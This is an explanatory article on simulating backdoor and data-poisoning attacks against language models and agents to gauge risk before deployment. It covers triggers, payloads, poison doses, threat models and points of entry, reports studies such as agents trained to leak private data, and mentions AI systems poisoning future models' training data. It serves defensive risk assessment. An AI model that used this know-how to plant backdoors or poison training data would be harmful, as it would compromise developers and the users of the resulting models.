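# Simulating backdoor attacks to estimate a model's backdoor risk before deployment

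## What a simulated backdoor attack is and what it measures

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition. Otherwise, the model works normally and scores well on ordinary tests. Someone who can alter the model's training data, or the training itself, can plant a backdoor. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text that developers collect from the public web and outside contractors, so many people could tamper with that text.

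A simulated backdoor attack is a test in which the developer acts as the attacker. Before releasing a model, the developer plants a harmless backdoor in a copy that users never receive, records how much tampering this took, and runs the usual checks on the copy to see whether they detect the backdoor.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a kitchen appliance company builds a support chatbot by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further, on 10,000 example conversations between customers and staff. To simulate an attack, someone on the security team rewrites 100 of those conversations so that the customer names one particular kettle and the reply ends with the unrelated word "marigold". The company then trains a copy of the chatbot on the altered set.

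The kettle's name is the *trigger*, the condition that activates the backdoor. The stray "marigold" is the *payload*, what the model does once triggered. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this the poison behaviour in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Planting behaviour by adding or altering training examples is *data poisoning*. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses that term only for attackers who control part of the training data, and uses "model poisoning" for those who interfere directly with the training process or the model's parameters.

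The *poison dose* here is 100 examples, or 1 percent of the data. Specifying whether a dose is a count or a percentage matters because the same 100 examples would be only 0.1 percent of a dataset of 100,000. The count may well be more informative, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models across a wide range of sizes.

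To test whether the backdoor worked, the team sends the copy 200 new messages that name the kettle and counts the replies that contain "marigold". If 186 do, the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 93 percent. The team also needs a *clean twin*, a second chatbot trained the same way on the unaltered conversations. The clean twin writes "marigold" in none of its 200 replies, so the team can attribute the full 93 percent to the poisoned data. A code word makes this comparison easy. If the payload were a recommendation for the more expensive of two kettles, the clean twin might make the same recommendation a third of the time anyway, and the raw success rate would overstate the attack's effect.

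*Clean performance* is how well the model does its ordinary work when no trigger is present. On 500 ordinary support questions, the backdoored copy gets 451 right (90.2 percent) and the clean twin gets 455 right (91.0 percent). The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points if we treat the two results as independent, so a gap of 0.8 points would give nobody a reason to look further. An attack that wrecked clean performance would hardly count as a backdoor, since the company would notice the chatbot's poor answers and not release it.

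Souly and colleagues add a measure of precision called near-trigger accuracy. They give the model inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it, and record how often the model behaves normally. For the chatbot, this would mean asking about a kettle with a similar name. An ordinary tester is more likely to find a backdoor by accident if it also fires on the wrong kettle.

"Clean accuracy" means different things in different papers. In the experiments where Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, it is the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024), it is accuracy on the ordinary task. A model could score 100 percent by the first definition even if its answers to ordinary prompts got worse.

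### History

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoors came later, and the first standard demonstration was *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), on image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result only if it reaches a target accuracy on images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer therefore tries to meet that target while also making the network give a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears.

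Gu and colleagues first put a backdoor in a network that read handwritten digits, using a small bright mark in a corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and at least 99.91 percent of the marked images received the label the attacker wanted. Their second network detected traffic signs, and the backdoor was meant to make it report a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. This worked on 90 to 94 percent of stop signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87 and 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for the network without a backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note on it, and the network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They pointed out that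 validation testing alone cannot detect the attack, because the customer's own test images contain no triggers.

Comparison with a clean network helps isolate a backdoor's effect. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it without knowing about the backdoor. The retrained network scored 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. But a network retrained from a clean original also dropped, from 72.7 to 70.2 percent, presumably because a sticker makes any sign a little harder to read. Subtracting that 2.5-point drop from 13.3 leaves about 11 points that can be attributed to the backdoor.

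These figures describe image classifiers from 2017 and don't show how a present-day chatbot would fare. Text was harder to attack at first. NIST explains that words are discrete, while pixels are continuous, and that an altered sentence should ideally keep its meaning so that the change goes unnoticed. The early attacks on language models that Fendley and colleagues describe resembled those on images, in that an inserted word caused a wrong classification. Researchers later used triggers such as a sentence structure, and payloads such as an insult in the model's reply.

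The move from labels to free text also made the measurement harder. An experimenter can check how a network classifies a stop sign by comparing its output with a label, but a person or another program has to judge whether a free-text reply counts as insulting, and the judge's mistakes make the attack success rate less accurate. This is one reason to prefer a payload like "marigold" in a simulation, since a plain text search can detect it.

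### Three different questions

Testing a model for backdoors can mean asking whether the model already contains one, how easily someone could plant one, or whether the developer's checks would detect it. A simulated attack can be used to test the last two, but not the first.

A simulated attack does not show whether a model already contains a backdoor, which depends on whether somebody has tampered with its training. Suppose that a contractor had slipped a backdoor into the support conversations a year before the kettle exercise, with a postcode as its trigger. Both the security team's copy and the clean twin would contain it, because the twin is free only of the poison that the team itself added. The attack success rate for the kettle could still be 93 percent, and the twin's score on ordinary questions could still be 91 percent. A developer who took these results as proof that the model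 had no backdoor would be mistaken.

How easily someone could plant a backdoor depends on the training process. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) introduces a tool to measure this for engineers who do not know which attack to expect. The tool estimates the "resistance point", the smallest percentage of poisoned training data at which the backdoor's success rate rises sharply. Searching for better training settings, without changing the rest of the training pipeline, made several kinds of backdoor three to five times harder to plant and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. A resistance point measured for one set of training choices may therefore not hold for another, even when the task is the same.

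Developers can test whether their checks would find a backdoor by running them on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using three models trained to sabotage the company without concealing it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two benign models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. An audit that missed a third of such models would still catch three out of three about 30 percent of the time. An overt saboteur is also easier to catch than a backdoored model, which behaves well until its trigger appears.

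The result also depends heavily on which backdoors the tester plants. Yan and colleagues ran three detection methods on small text classifiers from a standard benchmark, and the methods recognised between 69 and 81 percent of the backdoored ones. The researchers then built their own backdoored models, some with training settings outside the usual range. On a hate-speech dataset, one detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. The experiments covered a single small model and simple classification tasks, so the exact numbers may not transfer to large chatbots. Still, the findings are a good reason to distrust a detection rate reported without a description of the backdoors tested.

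An attacker has to plant a backdoor that works and keep it from being detected. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes experiments in which a red team plants backdoors and a blue team looks for them. The red team wins only if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in deployment. The attacker therefore loses if the checks always catch the backdoor, even if planting it took very little poison. A backdoor that nobody can find may be a win even if it takes a great deal of poison, provided the attacker can get that much into the training data.

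The simulation can indirectly help the developer investigate whether the real model is already compromised. The developer runs its checks on the real model, and the simulation gives some idea of how far to trust them. A clean result is stronger evidence from a check that found nine out of ten planted backdoors than from one that found two, provided that a real backdoor would resemble the planted ones. That is a large assumption, and the simulation cannot show that it holds.

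### Exposure is only one part of risk

*Exposure* is the most that any attacker with a stated level of access and amount of poisoned data could achieve against a given training process. An exposure figure is unclear without both conditions. For example, "the chatbot is 93 percent exposed" needs the added detail that the attacker could rewrite 100 of the 10,000 fine-tuning conversations and change nothing else.

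Exposure is the most that any attacker with the same access could achieve, so a simulation's measured success rate is a lower bound on it, sampling error aside. The security team made one attempt, with one trigger and one way of writing the examples, and reached 93 percent. A more skilled attacker might have reached 99 percent. If the team had reached only 4 percent, a better attacker might still have reached a much higher rate. A high rate is therefore proof of a weakness, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety.

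Exposure is only part of risk, even when it is measured perfectly. In most of the definitions of *risk* in NIST's computer security glossary, risk is a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it happens. One of them adds that likelihood depends on how easy the exploit is and how often attackers are currently trying. Measuring exposure helps estimate how easy the exploit is, but not whether anyone wants to attack this model, whether they could get at the training data, or what harm they could do if they succeeded.

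Two companies could have the same kettle chatbot and the same 93 percent result. One fine-tunes only on conversations that its own staff wrote and two people reviewed. The other collects conversations from a public forum where anyone can open an account. Access is far easier at the second company, but an attacker still has to create accounts and get past the moderators, which is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat an attacker's costs as roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. If the first company's chatbot can approve refunds while the second's can only quote from the manual, the possible harm is greater at the first company, and it is no longer obvious which company faces the greater risk. A developer has to estimate access and possible harm separately before it can calculate a risk.

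There is little evidence on whether anyone attempts backdoor attacks in practice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there had been no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models. NIST's 2025 report lists real cases of poisoning: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone fed doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, and none of the cases, as NIST describes them, involved a trigger. The lack of known backdoor attacks is not very reassuring, because nobody reports a backdoor that works as its maker intended.

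### The steps of an assessment

The developer first chooses an attacker to simulate, specifying who they are, what they can access and how many training examples they can alter. Within those limits, it plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model. It then measures the copy's attack success rate and its performance on clean inputs, and compares both with those of an otherwise identical model without the backdoor, usually testing several amounts of poisoned data. Next, it runs its ordinary checks on the copy, preferably using people who don't know which model has the backdoor. Finally, it has to decide how much it can infer about real attackers from one simulated attacker's success or failure.

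## Choosing which attacker to simulate

Before planting a backdoor, the developer has to decide which attacker to imitate. A simulated attacker who can rewrite any training example will get a different result from one who can only post on a public forum. A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. For a simulation, it fits on one page and has six entries: actor, goal, point of entry, knowledge of the training process, poison dose, and what counts as success.

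The developer should fill in the page before the first training run. Otherwise, after a successful attack, the developer may be tempted to decide that no real attacker could have altered so many examples.

### Writing the specification

It makes sense to choose the actor and the goal together, because the goal determines both the payload and who has to supply the trigger. A rival who wants a shop's chatbot to put customers off a certain kettle needs a trigger that ordinary customers will type. A thief will type the trigger personally, so it can be something no customer would ever enter.

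The point of entry is where the tampering happens, such as a public website, a purchased dataset or the company's own data store. The entry on knowledge should cover what the attacker does not know as well as what they do. For example, the attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) can use the web as any visitor or site owner can, and can test draft text on publicly released filtering tools. The attacker does not know which pages the developer will collect, and has no access to the training code, data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

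The dose should be the number of poisoned examples that reach training, which may be far smaller than the number the attacker sends out. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor whose payload was gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts that dose at about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or 0.00016 percent of the largest training run, and notes that 100 documents were generally too few. The paper also cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complicated as stealing data. A developer worried about a complicated payload needs to test one of similar difficulty.

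The team should define a successful attack by a threshold it can check. For example, the payload might have to appear in at least half of replies to prompts containing the trigger, while performance on other prompts stays within two points of that of the same model trained without the backdoor. If the attacker also has to get past the developer's checks, the developer should list those checks.

### What each attacker can reach

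Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, sort attackers by identity. They consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a leading AI model, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or theft. These are judgments rather than counts of past attacks. They also concern the most advanced models, and a thief might well target a simpler system, such as a shop's chatbot that can approve refunds.

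For a simulation, the attacker's access to the model or its training data matters more than their identity. The same state could publish poisoned web pages, sell a dataset or recruit an employee, and the developer would need a different test for each.

| Attacker | Point of entry | Likely knowledge | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes web text | Pages that developers collect | Public filtering tools, but not which pages the developer will use | Most of the text never reaches training |
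| Data or benchmark supplier | A dataset that the developer buys or downloads | The dataset and its intended use, but not the training settings | The developer has to accept the data, and may screen it |
| Supplier of base models | A model that the developer downloads and fine-tunes | The original training, but little about the fine-tuning | Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor |
| Employee | Internal data and training systems | Possibly the filters, settings and checks | Access controls, logs and colleagues |
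| AI system that generates training data | The examples or code it writes | Its instructions and any files it can open | Monitoring and human review |

An outsider has the least control. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted in comment sections would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies with their own text. Of these, 71.9 percent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 percent of pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into training.

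This estimate counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. An attacker who skipped such pages would succeed about 4 percent of the time and need only about 6,300 posts, if every site accepted them. But the inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged almost 1,700 tokens each, so 250 pages with a poisoned comment would contain much less of the attacker's text than 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues also examined automated web advertising, which failed entirely as a route because the main content of the ads never appeared in the text that developers extract.

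The better the filter, the more poisoned text an outsider has to publish. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an outsider would have to publish 287 million tokens to get the equivalent of 250 documents past it. That is only 0.00029 percent of the 100-trillion-token training set they assume.

Banerjee and Aarne also report one successful attack on a real product, which came after Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov stated in 2023 that no production model had a publicly known backdoor. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote.

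A data supplier can deliver poisoned data directly to a developer, without relying on the developer to happen to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning the data used in later training mostly requires an insider, because developers keep that data private. This seems too strict, since developers also buy such data, and their report also recommends extra scrutiny of outside vendors.

An employee may be able to read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet their private data less carefully than web text because they underestimate the risk from insiders. Senior staff can sometimes override security controls, and junior engineers often work directly with the data. An employee might also edit or replace the model's weights, which a simulation limited to data poisoning would miss.

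AI systems can already have similar access. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data and write research code for future ones. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists poisoning future models' training data as a separate pathway to harm. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model can pass on a trait to a new model through examples that seem unrelated to the trait, if both models derive from the same base model. A reviewer could read every example and find nothing wrong, so a simulation of this attacker has to test the trained model as well as the data. An outsider could also manipulate an AI system with no harmful aim of its own into producing poisoned examples.

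### Three points of entry compared

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility alongside two more familiar attacks on *agents*, which are language models that take actions such as calling a tool or clicking a link. Developers often train agents on recorded demonstrations, and may use a stronger "teacher" model to produce them cheaply. In all three main experiments, the payload was to send a user's private information to an outside server. The attacker knew what the agent could see and do, but not its weights or the details of the final training run.

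The researchers used two benchmarks: τ-Bench for tool use in retail and airline tasks, and WebArena for web browsing. Most of the agents had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Point of entry | Poison on τ-Bench | Attack success | Poison on WebArena | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97% | 454 examples (1%) | 99% |
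| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | 50% of the earlier training data | Above 90% | 25% of the earlier training data | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 200 examples (5%) | 100% | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 92% |

In the first experiment, the attacker posed as a data supplier. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the payload in 1 percent of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97 percent. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues also ran four screening models on the training data, and none caught more than 8 percent of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most on τ-Bench also flagged 52 percent of the harmless examples.

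In the second experiment, the attacker supplied a base model and the customer fine-tuned it on clean data. Such a supplier has no practical limit on how much poisoned data it uses, so the more useful variable is how much the customer trains the model afterwards. On τ-Bench, fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples left the attack success rate above 90 percent. A detector that examined how fine-tuning had changed the weights flagged every malicious case, but also 97 percent of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena samples. The starting models were very heavily poisoned, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor planted with little poisoned data would last as long.

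In the third experiment, the attacker controlled only a tool or web page that the teacher used, and placed instructions there. When the teacher obeyed them, the recording became a training example for the student. The planted instructions also served as the trigger, so the student might have obeyed them even without this training. It obeyed them in 17 percent of τ-Bench tasks and 41 percent of WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, and in 100 and 92 percent afterwards. A clean twin would have been a better comparison, because fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations might also change how readily an agent obeys such instructions.

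The attacker's point of entry greatly affected one of the checks. The screening model AprielGuard caught 3 percent of the poisoned WebArena examples when the attacker supplied them directly, but 69 percent when they came from the manipulated teacher. A developer who simulated only the manipulated teacher would greatly overestimate AprielGuard's effectiveness. Even at the 69 percent detection rate, more than 370 poisoned examples would have remained, and in the first experiment 225 were enough to produce the payload at least occasionally.

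The payload mattered too. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the agent completed only 5 percent of its tasks, so few that a developer would probably notice.

### When the developer has a reason to accept the poison

In the poisoned-environment experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of τ-Bench tasks the model completed from 23 to 44 percent. A developer who saw that improvement would want to keep the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack around this incentive. Their attacker publishes a benchmark, or a training set advertised as improving scores on one. The attack succeeds only if training on the material both raises the benchmark score and plants a backdoor.

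The experiments covered five scenarios, each with three tasks and two small models. In the simplest, the attacker poisons only the training data. In three others, the attacker poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on the questions themselves, on new examples that another model generates from them, or on those generated examples after removing any too close to the originals. In the last, the attacker controls both the training data and the test. Scores rose in all 30 combinations, and attack success rates ranged from 82 to 100 percent at poison doses of 2 to 10 percent.

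The simplest scenario is the most informative because the attacker has no influence over the test. Scores in this scenario rose by 2 to 37 points, but for two of the three tasks the baseline was a model with no extra fine-tuning, so much of the gain may come from ordinary training on the task. A developer who also had a clean dataset of the same kind might see no reason to prefer the poisoned one. When the attacker also writes the test, the score itself can be misleading, since the poisoned answer key marked the payload as correct on two of the tasks.

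Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not measure whether real developers would adopt the data. The attack was also much weaker when they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, succeeding at most 30 percent of the time. Even so, a team simulating a supplier should include the developer's usual process for choosing data, because a rise in scores may lead the developer to accept the poisoned data.

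### Typical and worst-case attackers

The developer also has to decide how skilled and well informed the simulated attacker should be. A typical attacker uses known methods and has ordinary knowledge, while a worst-case attacker knows everything that could help and adapts to the defences.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely results can differ between simulated attackers. It studies federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server to combine. The paper's worst-case attacker controls some of the participants, knows exactly how the server combines the changes, and sees the other participants' changes before sending its own. In the first set of experiments, on image classifiers with 20 participants, this attacker defeated all seven defences and never needed to control more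 than four participants.

Fenaux and colleagues then combined defences that cover each other's weaknesses. Three combinations kept the attacker's success rate below 50 percent, the researchers' threshold for a successful defence, even when the attacker controlled eight participants. Against one of these combinations, four older attacks that did not adapt succeeded between 3.1 and 3.8 percent of the time, while the worst-case attacker succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. A developer for whom one wrong answer in ten would be a disaster would need a much lower threshold.

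The lower figures are a better guide to everyday risk, assuming real attackers resemble the four tested, but they are little help in predicting how the defence would cope with someone who had studied it. The 35.5 percent helps show the defence's limits, though it is a poor estimate of everyday risk because a real participant would rarely see everyone else's changes in advance.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a defence able to withstand the strongest attacker will also withstand weaker ones. The logic is sound, but they could test only the attacks they thought of, and someone else may find a stronger one. Their results come from image classifiers, so their percentages should not go into a specification for a chatbot.

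The developer of a language model can specify a typical and a worst-case version of the same attacker. For an outsider who can place 40 examples in the training data, the typical version might copy a published method, while the worst-case version might know the filters and keep the best of many attempts. Only simulating the worst-case version comes close to measuring the model's exposure.

### Two specifications for one company

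Suppose the kitchen appliance company now lets its chatbot approve refunds. Staff wrote 8,000 of the chatbot's 10,000 training conversations, and the company draws the other 2,000 at random from 8,000 threads on its public customer forum. The security team writes one specification for an outsider and another for an employee.

| Entry | Outside poisoner | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A rival seller with several forum accounts | An engineer who prepares the training data |
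| Goal | Put customers off one kettle | Get refunds for an accomplice |
| Point of entry | Public forum threads | The data store, after filtering |
| Knowledge | Knows that the company trains on forum threads, but not which ones or how | Knows the filters, training settings and checks before release |
| Poison dose | 40 of 10,000 examples (0.4%) | 300 of 10,000 examples (3%) |
| Success | Payload in at least 50% of replies about the kettle; clean performance within 2 points of the clean twin's | Payload in at least 10% of triggered replies; clean performance within 2 points of the clean twin's; no check flags the model |

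The team bases the outsider's dose on how many of the rival's threads would reach training. It assumes the rival could open 240 threads and moderators would delete half. The company samples a quarter of the remaining threads, which would leave about 30 of the rival's. Chance could move that number by about 5 in either direction, so the team tests 40 to be cautious. The team bases the employee's dose on the threshold for an alert, which goes to a manager when one account changes more than 300 conversations before a training run.

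The success thresholds differ because the rival has to influence many customers, while the accomplice needs only one refund and can keep asking. At a 10 percent success rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one refund 88 percent of the time.

To test the outsider's attack, the company has to put harmless test posts through a private copy of its moderation, sampling and filtering. If the filters remove half of them, the dose of 40 is too high. The employee adds the poison after filtering, so that test instead needs an attack designed by someone who has read the plans for the company's checks, and auditors who don't know which model contains the backdoor. The company also has to find out whether its access logs would reveal the employee's changes. Ordinary product testing might uncover the rival's backdoor, since testers are bound to ask about the kettle, but they would have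 no reason to type the accomplice's trigger.

The two tests could easily give opposite results. In the τ-Bench experiments, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 100 were enough for near-total success. If the chatbot had a similar threshold, the company could correctly conclude that the rival's attack had failed, even though one of its own engineers could still plant a backdoor.

If the company can run only one test at first, simulating the employee is usually the better choice. If the well-informed employee fails with 300 examples, the less informed rival is unlikely to succeed with 40, although this isn't certain because their triggers and payloads differ. If the employee succeeds, the company still knows little about the risk from the rival and has to run the other test.

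## Training the simulated attacker and planting the backdoor

The developer copies its own training process, or uses a cheaper model in place of the real one, and picks a harmless payload. It trains some copies on clean data and others with different amounts of poisoned data, repeating each run with different random seeds (numbers that set the data order and other random parts of training). Each copy then gets all the further training the real model would receive before release, and the developer tests the final version. The hardest part is choosing the poisoned examples, because two sets of the same size can give completely different results.

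### Copying the training process

The best copy of the real training run uses the same starting model, data and settings, and changes only the poisoned examples. The kettle company can make such copies because fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 conversations takes little compute. A company whose training run lasts for months can't repeat it dozens of times, so it needs a *proxy model*, a model that is smaller or takes less compute to train, to test in place of the one it will deploy.

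In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested whether short training runs can guide longer ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to show one of three payloads: refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command, or agreeing to harmful requests. About 1,500 short runs on small datasets helped them learn which sets of poisoned examples worked. They then tried about ten promising sets in longer runs with more clean data. The best sets succeeded between 58 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the payload, while random sets averaged between 20 and 34 percent. A developer can therefore do most of its searching on a scaled-down version of its own training process and use longer runs to confirm the results.

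Switching to a different model is riskier. Muhamed and colleagues took the sets they selected for Llama and used them on nine other models. For two of the payloads, the selected sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models. For the third payload, they did so on only four. A failed attack on a proxy from another model family is therefore weak evidence about the model the developer will deploy.

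Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows, including in their fine-tuning experiments. If the proxy trains on a tenth of the data, the developer should therefore start with the attacker's full count of poisoned examples rather than a tenth of it.

Batch size can determine whether a simulated attack succeeds. In most of their experiments, Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch training, in which the model processes the entire dataset before each weight update. This makes runs easier to reproduce, but developers normally train on small random batches. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples the same, the attack success rate was 0 percent with full batches and as high as 71 percent in individual runs with small ones. This is probably because a full batch dilutes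 the poison at every step, while a poisoned example in a small batch has much more influence on that step. A developer who tested only with full batches would have wrongly concluded that the model was resistant to the attack.

### Choosing a harmless payload

The payload should do no damage if the model escapes. It should also be easy to score and about as hard to learn as the behaviour the developer is worried about, and those two aims can conflict. For example, adding the word "marigold" is easy to score, but a model may learn to do that more easily than to steer a customer away from a product.

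To simulate the rival seller's attack, the kettle company could train the copy to recommend an invented kettle whenever a customer asks about the targeted one. The copy still has to work the recommendation into a relevant answer, and the company can score the attack by searching the answers for the invented name. To simulate the employee's attack, the company could train the copy to call a dummy refund function that only writes a line to a log.

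An invented name also avoids a problem in *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), where one payload was to recommend a well-known brand when the user mentioned its product category. A clean Llama 3.1 model already named the target brand in 26 to 36 percent of replies, depending on the category. After training on 10 poisoned examples, the model named one of these brands in 61 percent of replies, up from 33 percent for the clean model, so the poison accounts for roughly 28 percentage points. A Qwen 2.5 model trained on the same number of poisoned examples named the brand in 31 percent of replies. Li and colleagues do not give a clean rate for Qwen, and if it was close to Llama's, the attack on Qwen had little or no effect.

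### Training the clean twins

A clean twin should differ from the backdoored copy only in the poison. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, use such pairs to build a defence that removes a backdoor from a model without knowing its trigger. In the simulation stage, they take a public dataset and a known attack, then fine-tune the same base model twice with identical settings. One run includes the poison and the other does not. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives what they call a backdoor vector:

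*v* = *θ*(backdoored) − *θ*(clean)

Here *θ* is the list of all the weights that training can change. Both models learned the ordinary task, so most of that learning cancels out in the difference between their weights, and what remains is largely due to the backdoor. Chen and colleagues repeated this for several datasets and attacks, and found that about 50 pairs per dataset gave stable results. They then averaged the vectors and weakened the matching parts of a suspect model's weights.

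They also tested subtracting the original base model's weights instead of the twin's. On a dataset of film reviews, the four attacks still succeeded 46 to 74 percent of the time after the defence, compared with 4 to 16 percent with twins. On a dataset of emotions, subtracting the base weights removed so much ordinary learning that accuracy fell below 25 percent for all four attacks. Comparing a backdoored model with its starting point mixes the effects of the poison with those of normal training.

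A developer measuring exposure should not copy two features of the pairs in *Plato's Form*. Chen and colleagues adjusted the dose of poison and the training settings until each attack succeeded nearly every time. This makes sense for studying what backdoors look like, but it can't show how little poison an attacker needs. They also added the poisoned examples to the clean dataset, so the backdoored model had more training data than its twin. The kettle company can avoid this difference by giving the twin the original version of every conversation it rewrites for the backdoored copy.

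Each twin should also use the same random seed as its backdoored partner. Otherwise, some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

### Running several doses and seeds

To simulate the rival seller, whose specification allows 40 poisoned examples, the kettle company might test doses of 10, 20, 40 and 80, with five seeds each. Adding five runs at a dose of 400 and five clean twins would make 30 runs.

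The team includes a dose of 400, far more than the rival could manage, to check that the attack itself works. If the payload never appears even at that dose, the team should suspect a bug or a badly designed attack before concluding that the model is resistant. For example, the trigger might be missing from the test prompts, or the data-cleaning script might have deleted the poisoned conversations.

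The team should train with more than one seed at each dose, because when Muhamed and colleagues trained with small batches, success varied from seed to seed even on the same data. The team should keep every result, including the failures, and use the spread to calculate a confidence interval. It should also try different sets of poisoned examples at each dose, since running another seed can't make up for a poorly chosen set.

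### Continuing through every training stage

Developers often train a model in several stages. Suppose the kettle company fine-tunes its chatbot on support conversations, then on conversations about new products, and finally compresses the weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A backdoor planted in the support conversations has to survive both the second fine-tuning and the compression to work in the deployed chatbot.

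Li and colleagues measured how well backdoors survived further fine-tuning on clean data. On Llama 3.1, 200 clean examples reduced the success of the brand recommendation attack from 96 to 73 percent. For an attack that made the model state a falsehood about a company, success fell from 98 to 69 percent. In a third task, a larger model learned to give scientific papers favourable reviews, and further training on clean reviews cut the attack's success from as much as 56 percent to zero. A developer who skipped this stage would have overestimated the threat from all three backdoors, slightly for the first two and greatly for the third.

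Leaving an earlier training stage out of the simulation can have the opposite effect, making the model look safer than it is. When Li and colleagues trained the reviewing model on clean and poisoned reviews together from the start, the attack succeeded less than 23 percent of the time, even with half the data poisoned. When the model first learned to review papers from clean data, the attack succeeded 56 percent of the time with the same share of poisoned data.

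The kettle company should test the copy after each stage to see where the backdoor weakens. But it should base its release decision on the last test, on the compressed chatbot with its usual instructions and filters switched on.

### The attacker's search problem

The specification limits how many examples the attacker can poison, but not which ones. Choosing them well is a search problem. Let *P* be the pool of poisoned examples the attacker could supply, *S* the set it chooses, and *k* the poison dose as a count. *A*(*S*) is the attack success rate after the model trains on the clean data and *S*, and *C*(*S*) is its clean performance. *C*₀ is the clean twin's performance, and *d* is the largest drop the attacker can risk. The attacker wants to

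maximise *A*(*S*) over all *S* ⊆ *P* with |*S*| ≤ *k*, subject to *C*₀ − *C*(*S*) ≤ *d*.

For the kettle company's rival, *k* is 40 and *d* is 2 percentage points. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave an early version of this problem for image classifiers, with a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum drop. Muhamed and colleagues left clean performance out of the formula. They checked separately for the payload appearing without the trigger, and found that it always did so less than 5 percent of the time.

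Nobody can calculate *A*(*S*) by reading the examples. It depends on the model's final weights, which depend on how the examples interact with each other and with the clean data throughout training. To learn how well one set works, the developer has to train a model on it and test the result.

If the team drafts 500 poisoned conversations and wants the best set of 40, it has about 2 × 10⁵⁹ sets to choose from. Li and colleagues report that one fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 5.5 minutes. At that speed, even 1,500 runs would take one processor nearly six days. If each run took a day, the same runs would take more than four years.

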